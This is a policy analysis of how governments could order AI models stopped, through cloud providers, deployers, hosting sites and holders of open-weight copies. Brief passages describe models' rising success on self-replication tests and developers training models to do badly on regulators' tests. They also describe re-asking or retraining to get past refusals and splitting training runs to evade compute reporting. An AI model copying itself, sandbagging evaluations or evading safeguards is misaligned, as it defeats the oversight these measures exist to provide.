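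An American order to Amazon or Microsoft could extend to their data centres abroad, although local law might forbid them to obey it. To reach foreign-owned data centres, the United States has to rely on the foreign government or on its own control over the chip supply. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. Heim and colleagues thought that oversight through cloud companies would succeed only if many countries adopted it.

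### Splitting a run over several sites

A developer can also split one training run between data centres. Each site trains its own copy of the weights on different data, and the sites combine their changes at intervals. Slow connections between the sites make this slower than training in one place, but the developer can compensate by combining the changes less often.

If the sites belong to two cloud companies, each company sees only its own part of the run. Both may notice large, regular transfers to machines elsewhere, because cloud companies measure data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes bill for it. But neither can tell how many chips the other has rented out, so a government would need records from both to count them all.

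A developer could also train a model partly on one company's computers and partly on another's, so that neither company performs enough computation to have to report it. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose recording how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation. Renting 60,000 chips for two weeks would then attract attention even if the customer left before reaching the reporting threshold.

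The November rule partly deals with splitting by adding up the capacity that a restricted company gets across "linked" data centres, which Katten says include sites that share resources or balance work between them. This helps more when a cloud company has divided a customer's work between its own buildings than when the customer links two owners' data centres itself and tells neither owner.

### Falling computing needs

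An order that covers only clusters above a certain size will miss more and more over time, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation, such as better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

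At that rate, a run that needs 60,000 chips today would need about 7,500 in two years. Across the estimate's range, the number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to about 18,000, so any fixed limit would be a guess. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, could fall faster or more slowly.

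The most advanced models may still need giant clusters, because developers use much of the saving to train better models. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. An order against large clusters can delay the first company to reach a new ability, but it will gradually have less effect on the companies that follow. Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so cutting off a large cluster does little to stop copies that already exist.

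### Is compute too blunt a target?

The best argument for acting on the computers is that the ones needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. They fill a building that uses as much electricity as a city, while the model's weights can be hidden on a storage drive. Critics can fairly object that an order should act on the danger, and that chips are not dangerous in themselves. Most chips do harmless work, and their owner often cannot tell which customer is doing the harmful kind.

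The reply is strong for the largest runs and weaker for smaller ones. A cluster of 60,000 H100 chips would need roughly 80 megawatts, less than the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking a site. The local power company would certainly notice it, but a foreign government might not. A cluster at the limit in the November rule would need only about one megawatt. People can also move chips in secret. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

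An order to the owner of the computers would probably work best alongside an order to the developer. The developer knows which job to stop and can save its work properly. The owner can cut off the chips if the developer does not comply, and its billing records can help officials check the developer's account. When a company such as Google trains its models on its own chips, officials would not have a separate owner's records to check and would have to send inspectors.

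## Can an order bind the businesses that build on a model?

An order can also go to the businesses that deploy a model, which are sometimes the only ones able to act. Hospitals, banks and taxi companies already answer to regulators that can fine them or take away their licences, so an official may find it easier to stop one of them than to stop the developer.

### When the developer can't or won't stop the model

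The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors, which then runs it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the department deploys it. Anthropic also cannot see what the department's staff ask the model. In June the company switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but only the department and its contractors could have switched off Claude Gov.

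Like the Pentagon, a hospital that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it if the developer goes out of business or is ordered to stop its service. An order to the hospital would stop the hospital's copy, but not any copies it had passed on to others.

The developer may also be abroad. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued urgent orders against two foreign chatbots, with different results. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and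 offered to cooperate. The Garante then agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made the required changes by 30 April, according to its announcement *ChatGPT*.

On 30 January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the two Chinese companies that provide the DeepSeek chatbot. According to the Garante (2025), the companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the Garante imposed the order anyway and warned of administrative and criminal sanctions. Sanctions are hard to enforce against a company with no money or staff in the country. An Italian firm that ran DeepSeek's weights for its own customers would have an office in Italy and be subject to the same data law, but the order named only the two Chinese companies.

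### One model in a hospital and a bank

An order to a deployer also makes sense when the danger lies in one use of a model. Suppose a hospital group and a bank use the same hosted model. The hospital group uses it to sort patients' messages by urgency and suggest drug doses, while the bank uses it to draft letters and check loan paperwork. A pharmacist then discovers that the model sometimes suggests adult doses for small children.

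If the government orders the developer to stop serving the model, both the bank and the hospital group lose it. The bank can no longer use it for letters, even though the dosing error behind the order could not happen in a bank. A health regulator could instead order the hospital group to stop using the model for doses in all its hospitals. The bank would be unaffected, and the hospitals could still use the model to sort messages. An inspector could check compliance by looking at the dosing screen on a ward.

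Other hospitals may use the same model for dosing, so the regulator would have to address its order to every hospital it licenses, much as the Federal Aviation Administration addressed its order to every American operator of the 737 MAX.

A different fault would call for a different order. Suppose hidden text in a document can make the model follow a stranger's instructions. Someone could use this to get a false loan approved at the bank or to copy medical records from the hospital. Every business that lets the model read outside documents would be at risk, so the government would do better to direct its order to the developer, who can repair or withdraw the model for all of them at once. Officials may not know on the first evening which kind of fault they are dealing with. If the only evidence concerned doses, they could reasonably start with a narrow order to the hospital and widen it later.

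California issued a narrow order of this kind on 24 October 2023, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended two permits held by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The permits were for commercial deployment and for testing without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the suspension took effect at once and had no set end. Three weeks earlier, a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped her. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the DMV also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the full details of the crash. Cruise replied that it had shared its video quickly and voluntarily.

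Cruise had developed its own driving system, so it was both developer and deployer. The DMV restricted what the cars could do on public roads but did not restrict the software itself. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver in the car, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. The DMV had authority only in California, but Cruise then halted its robotaxis across the United States, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

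### The government as a customer

A government can control what its own offices use without a licensing law. The October 2026 order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies worked this way. Governments can also control their contractors' choices through contract terms, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Later that day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his announcement barred a company that cleaned offices on a military base from using Claude to write its invoices.

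Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic did not have to switch anything off, and Hegseth had said the company would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

| Order | Target | Addressee | Effect |
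|---|---|---|---|
| California on Cruise, 2023 | Driverless testing and deployment on the state's roads | Cruise | Driverless service stopped in California, and Cruise then stopped it nationwide |
| Italy on ChatGPT, 2023 | Processing of Italian users' personal data | OpenAI | OpenAI blocked users in Italy |
| Italy on DeepSeek, 2025 | Processing of Italian users' personal data | Two Chinese companies | A legal ban, which the companies had said in advance could not apply to them |
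| US on DeepSeek, 2026 | DeepSeek's products and services that use its model | Civilian federal agencies | Agencies had to remove them; everyone else could keep them |
| Pentagon on Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and contract work | Pentagon offices and contractors | Removal over 180 days; Anthropic's other business could continue |

### The courts on the Anthropic designation

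Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and by late November it had won one case and lost the other.

In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in that case (10 U.S.C. § 3252) concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not covert sabotage. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

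The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives are good. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied on the training itself and on the possibility of future updates, according to Herbert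 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority's reading is broad enough that it might cover any leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a developer was necessary for national security and that milder measures would not be enough.

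On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

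For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also gives officials no power over a hospital or bank that does no work for the Pentagon.

### Finding every deployer

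An aviation authority has a list of airlines, but nobody has a complete list of the businesses that use a particular model. The developer knows its direct customers. Some of those customers sell products to other businesses, whose names the developer may never see.

Several companies can stand between a hospital and the model. The hospital buys record-keeping software from one company. That company pays a second company to summarise doctors' notes, and the second company reaches the model through a cloud platform. If officials order the hospital to stop using the model, the hospital may not know that it uses it. An order to the software company would work better, because one change to its product would remove the model from every hospital that bought the software. Officials should look for the business in the chain that supplies the most users and can still separate the dangerous use from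 the others.

An intermediary may also switch between models without telling its customers. Even a single service can use more than one model. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sessions, according to MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026).

Federal agencies ran into this problem when they tried to remove Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and to remove it where it was a subcontractor. Leaders at Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. A firewall can stop an employee from opening Claude, but it would not stop another company's product from sending the employee's question to Claude from that company's servers.

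Defence contractors have to trace these connections for themselves. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, and to check carefully what any certificate asks them to promise. A certificate is only as reliable as the contractor's knowledge of its suppliers. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models. For example, if a contractor had used Claude to write part of a program a year earlier, deleting Claude from its computers would not remove that code, and rewriting the code might not improve security.

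Many businesses went further than the law required, probably because they could not tell how far the ban extended. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An unclear order to deployers can therefore stop much more activity than the issuer has the power to prohibit.

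### When a model disappears overnight

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, software that called either model began receiving error messages. Businesses had no grace period in which to move to another model, according to the developer's post *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*. Legion LegalTech called the harm existential, but it was suing the government and had reason to put its case strongly. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so most businesses had not had time to depend on it. Cutting off a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

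The hospital in the earlier example might receive 3,000 messages a day. If the order stops the hospital's sorting model on a Friday evening, a nurse who spends one minute on each message would need 50 hours to read one day's messages. Some patients with urgent symptoms would wait longer as a result. A bank whose letters went out late would be harmed much less.

Notice would let a business test a replacement and arrange extra staff. In February, some agencies cut off Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, despite the six-month phase-out. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to work out what depended on Claude and find alternatives, which would have been safer to do beforehand.

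But a notice period also leaves the danger in place. Hegseth had found an urgent national security need to act immediately, yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that requiring it to keep supplying the Pentagon while banning contractors from using it was contradictory. A fair reply is that an army may distrust a supplier in the long run and still not want to replace its software in the middle of a conflict. An order against a model that is giving children the wrong doses could not allow six months. It could end the model's use for dosing the same day, forbid any new use, and allow two weeks to replace it for message sorting.

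A fallback model would make even a sudden order less disruptive. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, that Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. A business that had already tested its product on Opus 4.8 could have switched quickly, though perhaps with worse results. The February announcements named the whole company, so an agency needed a model from a different developer. Hospitals and other critical services should therefore test a fallback from a second company and keep a way of doing the work by hand.

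The government could also exempt critical services. This works well when the danger comes from people misusing the model. For example, letting a hospital's nurses keep Fable 5 would not have given hackers much help. It works badly when the danger is the model's own mistakes, because the services that most need an exemption are often the ones where a mistake does the most harm. An exemption should then come with conditions, such as having a nurse read every message that the model marks as routine.

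Officials would have to decide before an emergency who qualifies for an exemption. Lutnick's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again came two weeks after the cut-off. The developer also needs a way to serve exempt customers differently from others, which can take time to arrange. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. To restore what the agency needed, Anthropic had to work with the government and the companies that supplied the model.

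## How could an order reach copies the developer does not hold?

What a government can do about a copy of a model depends mostly on who has it. A health regulator can order a hospital to stop using a model because it knows where the hospital is. But people whom officials cannot identify may also have copies of the weights, and other copies may be in countries where the order has no force.

### Who holds the copies

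The easiest copies to reach are those held by partners the developer chose, such as a cloud company that runs the model under contract. The developer knows who they are. A government can order the developer to withdraw its permission, and can order each partner in its territory to seal or delete the weights.

A licence can create a similar list even when the weights are public. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may train the model further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Mistral should therefore know its lawful hosts, but it has no list of the businesses that run the model for themselves.

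To reach people who download public weights, it is most useful to address the order to the site that hosts the file. A government can order the site to remove the file and hand over any records of who downloaded it. Hugging Face is an American company, but its page *Kimi K2.6*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site. An American order could remove the file from Hugging Face and leave it on ModelScope. A government could also forbid everyone in its territory to keep or run the file, but the ban would mostly catch people who run it openly.

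A thief will not obey an order, so the government has to order companies to act instead. It can require the developer to report the theft and supply digital fingerprints of the stolen model weights, then tell hosting sites and cloud companies to refuse files that match. This doesn't help much if a foreign intelligence service keeps the weights on its own machines.

Other companies hold versions they made themselves. Nvidia's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed version of Moonshot's model. The American chip maker put it on Hugging Face on 13 May, about three weeks after Moonshot released the original. The US government has little power over Moonshot, but it could order Nvidia to withdraw its version. This would require a separate order, because an order to Moonshot would not bind anyone else.

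A model might also copy itself onto other machines, and the government could then order the owner of those machines to shut them down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025. AISI thought real attempts were unlikely to succeed and had no evidence of a model trying unprompted.

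### How quickly a copy spreads

Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot also publishes a smaller version that stores most of the weights in four bits each by rounding them more coarsely, a process called quantisation. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives its size as about 594 gigabytes.

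Many offices and some homes have a connection of one gigabit per second. A byte is eight bits, so sending 594 gigabytes takes 594 × 8 = 4,752 seconds, or about 79 minutes. A two-terabyte portable drive could hold three copies of a file that size.

Copies can also multiply. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person every 79 minutes, the number of copies doubles each time. At that rate, one copy of Kimi K2.6 could become 32 in the time Anthropic took to switch off Fable 5, and about 500 in twelve hours. Real sharing would be less regular, since some people have slow connections, but file-sharing networks also let people pass on pieces of a file before they have all of it.

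Running the model takes more equipment than storing it. Discoverer says it needs about 640 gigabytes of chip memory, which a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can provide. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, lists the same eight chips, or four of Nvidia's newer B300s for the compressed version. Hugging Face names Dell servers that can run it, so a company can buy a suitable machine ready-made.

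Other people have made the model smaller still.

| Version of Kimi K2.6 | File size | Time to copy at one gigabit per second | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, 16-bit | About 2 TB | About 4 hours 27 minutes | More than one eight-chip H200 server |
| Moonshot, 4-bit | About 594 GB | 79 minutes | One server with eight H200 chips |
| REAM-25%, which merges some of the model's parts | About 422 GB | 56 minutes | Four H200 chips |
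| Unsloth's compressed version | 340 GB | 45 minutes | About 350 GB of memory, which can be ordinary computer memory |

Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* recommends the full model to anyone whose hardware can run it, because its quality is higher. Unsloth, which specialises in shrinking models, reports that its version produces more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is faster than most people read.

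In the example used for cloud companies, training a leading model took 60,000 chips. Running Kimi K2.6 takes eight chips, about 1 per cent of the computing capacity at which the November rule on remote use of chips starts to apply. The server would draw roughly ten kilowatts. An official watching electricity use or large chip rentals would not notice it.

### What should the order name?

The table also shows how hard it is to define what an order covers. The four versions have different digital fingerprints, though all came from one model. An order that named only Moonshot's 4-bit file would not cover the other three, or any version that someone had trained further, even for a few minutes.

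Identifying the model by its public name is no more reliable. Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on its own service on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three weeks of extra training in between had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. According to Mistral, its score on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. An order against "Mistral Large 4" on 10 October would have described a weaker model than the one people later downloaded, and Mistral and officials could have disputed whether the two versions were the same model.

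Officials might describe what the model can do instead of naming it. An order against "any model that can find flaws in software" would reach every version of Kimi K2.6, whatever its owner called it. It would also cover Antares, a family of open-weight models that Cisco released for finding vulnerabilities in code, and could cover small models that nobody considers dangerous, such as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

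A test score would be more exact, but the choice of test would decide which models the order covers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models on its cyber index in October. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, however, GLM-5.3 scored 36 per cent, behind Kimi K3 at 41 and Mistral Large 4 at 51, according to a chart that Mistral published. An order with a threshold of 40 per cent on that index would have missed the model that Epoch AI ranked first. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the chosen test.

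An order works better if it names a parent model and everything derived from it, much as the Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders do. Light further training changes most weights only slightly, so an expert who has both files can usually show that one came from the other. This is harder to prove when someone has merged or removed parts of the model, and hardest with distillation, because the new model's weights need not resemble the old ones.

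An order would also need to describe the model differently for different recipients. Hugging Face can search automatically for files that match a list of fingerprints, but it can't easily judge whether a stranger's model descends from Kimi K2.6. Nvidia knows which model it compressed, so it can obey an order that covers derivatives. A government would probably have to send hosting sites a list of files, update it as new versions appeared, and use the broader wording about derivatives for companies that know where their models came from.

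### Gun files and free speech

Governments have tried several times to act against files and software that had already spread. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published designs for the Liberator, a mostly 3D-printed pistol. Forbes reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days. On 8 May the State Department told Wilson to take down ten files while it decided whether export law covered them. It reasoned that posting a file where foreigners can download it may count as exporting it.

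The State Department's letter led Wilson to take the files down, but it had no effect on the copies other people had already posted on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech and that the letter was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one against suspending the restrictions while the case went on. The majority compared the possible harms without deciding whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that files published in the meantime would stay online essentially for ever even if the group lost, whereas the group could still publish later if it won. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the government was plainly restraining speech.

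The government settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the group's costs. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan on 31 July, the day before Wilson intended to publish. By then the dispute over whether the group could post the files on its own website had lasted five years, and anyone who wanted the files could get them elsewhere.

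The majority's reasoning about permanence applies to weights at least as well as to gun files. It favours the government before release, but helps it much less afterwards, because an order can no longer prevent the permanent harm. A developer could also make the speech argument, though weights are harder to defend as speech than a design drawing because no human can read weights. But people do publish them to share research, and courts have not settled the question.

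### Deleting files from other people's computers

The government can sometimes skip the order and delete the file itself. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed malicious scripts that hackers had installed as back doors on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. The FBI sent a command through each back door that made the computer delete the script. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or remove any other malware they had left.

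A larger operation ended in January 2025. The Justice Department said the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to steal data, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Infected machines kept contacting a server at a known internet address, and French police and the French security company Sekoia had gained control of that address. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI used under nine warrants, the first obtained in August 2024.

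These operations show that a court can approve deletion on thousands of machines without hearing each owner first. But unlike the malware, a file of weights doesn't contact a server and has no command to delete itself. The owners of the infected computers were also victims, while someone who holds a copy of the weights usually wants to keep it. The federal rule that allows one warrant to cover many districts applies to computers that hackers have damaged, so it wouldn't cover the computer of a researcher who downloaded a model from Hugging Face.

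The FBI's method would work better on copies of the weights that a thief had hidden on other people's hacked servers. The owners would have no reason to object to the deletion, and a judge could treat the case much like the earlier ones, but officials would still have to find the servers.

### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in August 2022, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it, but its developers had already given up the power to change or remove its main programs.

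Six users challenged the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody owned them and nobody could stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

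The sanctions reduced use while they lasted. The project's website went offline, and GitHub removed its code and suspended its developers' accounts. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the next 30 days. The programs kept running, and people who knew how could still use them without the website.

Published weights are similar in that their developer can no longer withdraw them, but each copy sits on a machine that somebody owns and does nothing until that person runs it. An order forbidding named companies to run a model would not depend on who owns the model, so the ruling would not necessarily defeat it. The ruling is a bigger problem for laws that act on a foreign owner's property, because a government would have to show that somebody still owned the weights after publishing them.

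### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent send pieces of it to one another, so there was no central site to close.

Meta sent takedown notices under copyright law. A hosting site that promptly removes material after such a notice is protected from damages claims, so it has a strong reason to comply. GitHub removed a program that helped people download the weights. The BitTorrent copies stayed available, and the full set of files, about 219 gigabytes, could be copied in half an hour over a one-gigabit connection.

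New versions appeared almost at once. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, made by training the smallest LLaMA model further on 52,000 examples for less than $600. Later that month another group announced Vicuna. To respect Meta's licence, the group published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and Meta's. Anyone who had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to get a working model. A search for either Meta's files or Vicuna's finished weights would have missed the published differences.

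In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and the leaked files stopped mattering much. The notices had removed the most convenient links for a few months at most, and they depended on Meta wanting the files gone. Copyright would not help a government remove Moonshot's weights, because Moonshot wants people to have them. The government would need its own legal power to order hosting sites to remove them.

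### What an order against one closed model buys

If the US government had kept Fable 5 switched off, someone who wanted its abilities could have waited for an open-weight model to catch up. The order would therefore have delayed access to those abilities by roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
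| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI notes that open models' general lag was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

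On these figures, an order against Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, would have kept its abilities from people who rely on open models until between October 2026 and January 2027. The later date looks more realistic for hacking abilities. In mid-October, four months after the release, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index still matched only closed models from several months before Fable 5.

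However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which requires the model to turn a flaw into a working attack. Fable 5's safeguards may have blocked some of the test questions, in which case its score would understate its ability. An order might therefore delay access to one hacking skill by two months and to another by much longer.

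The figures also describe the past. On 17 June, during the Fable 5 suspension, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 51 on a general index and Fable 5 at 60. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but that delay doesn't show how long an open model would need to go from 51 to 60. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results can't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gives some reason to expect a longer wait. K3 beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it could not manage the hardest exploits and suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall.

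*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate open models' lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. It also found that tests may overstate the lag, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give about eight months. For an order against one leading closed model, a reasonable estimate of the lag is four to eight months. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

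The order causes a shorter delay for someone who can pay for a rival closed model. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between one leading laboratory's major releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026. A competitor might match the banned model within weeks, though the government could send the competitor an order too. The delay is shorter still if the banned model was already several months old, because an open equivalent may exist.

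Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability only helps if defenders can use the time. AISI calls the period before such an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Mozilla used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times what an earlier Claude model had found. An order that also cuts off Mozilla uses up the buffer without allowing such repairs. Lutnick's second letter in June came closer to serving the purpose of the delay, because it gave Mythos 5 back to listed organisations.

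### Before release or after?

An order to Mistral on 28 October could have kept the weights of Mistral Large 4 from the public, but by 30 October an order could not have recalled copies that people had already saved. Safeguards trained into the model are a weak substitute for recall. Mistral reports that its model refused 96.6 per cent of harmful hacking requests in tests, but a person who holds the weights can often train that behaviour away. Retraining may not even be necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and testers got answers by asking again a few times.

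Developers often leave a gap before they publish a model's weights. Mistral's lasted 23 days, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. A government could use this time to test the model and, if necessary, forbid publication. So far the tests have tended to come too late. AISI planned to examine Kimi K3 after Moonshot had released the weights, when an order could no longer keep them private. The joint test found that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development.

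Such an order has to come from a government with power over the developer, which means France or the European Union for Mistral and China for Moonshot and Z.ai. The United States could stop an American company from publishing a model, and a Chinese company could publish a similar one a few months later. An early order also rests on a prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, the order takes a useful tool from people who would have done no harm with it. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including that users can keep their data private and that no provider can change or withdraw a model they depend on. The hospital that lost its message-sorting model overnight might have preferred an open one for that last reason.

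Defenders use open models as well. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. His point is persuasive for the most dangerous abilities, where a few successful attacks could do great harm, but weaker for ordinary models whose abilities attackers can already get elsewhere.

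People who oppose early orders can reply that a government keeps some control after release. Most people will not buy an eight-chip server but will use a company that runs the model for them, and that company has an address, customers and many chips. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices, and one with DeepSeek V4-Pro about $1.19, so renting is far cheaper than buying. Orders to hosting companies and download sites would push out casual users, as the Tornado Cash sanctions did. The orders would also make it harder to run thousands of copies at once, because that would require renting a large cluster, whose owner could report or refuse the customer.

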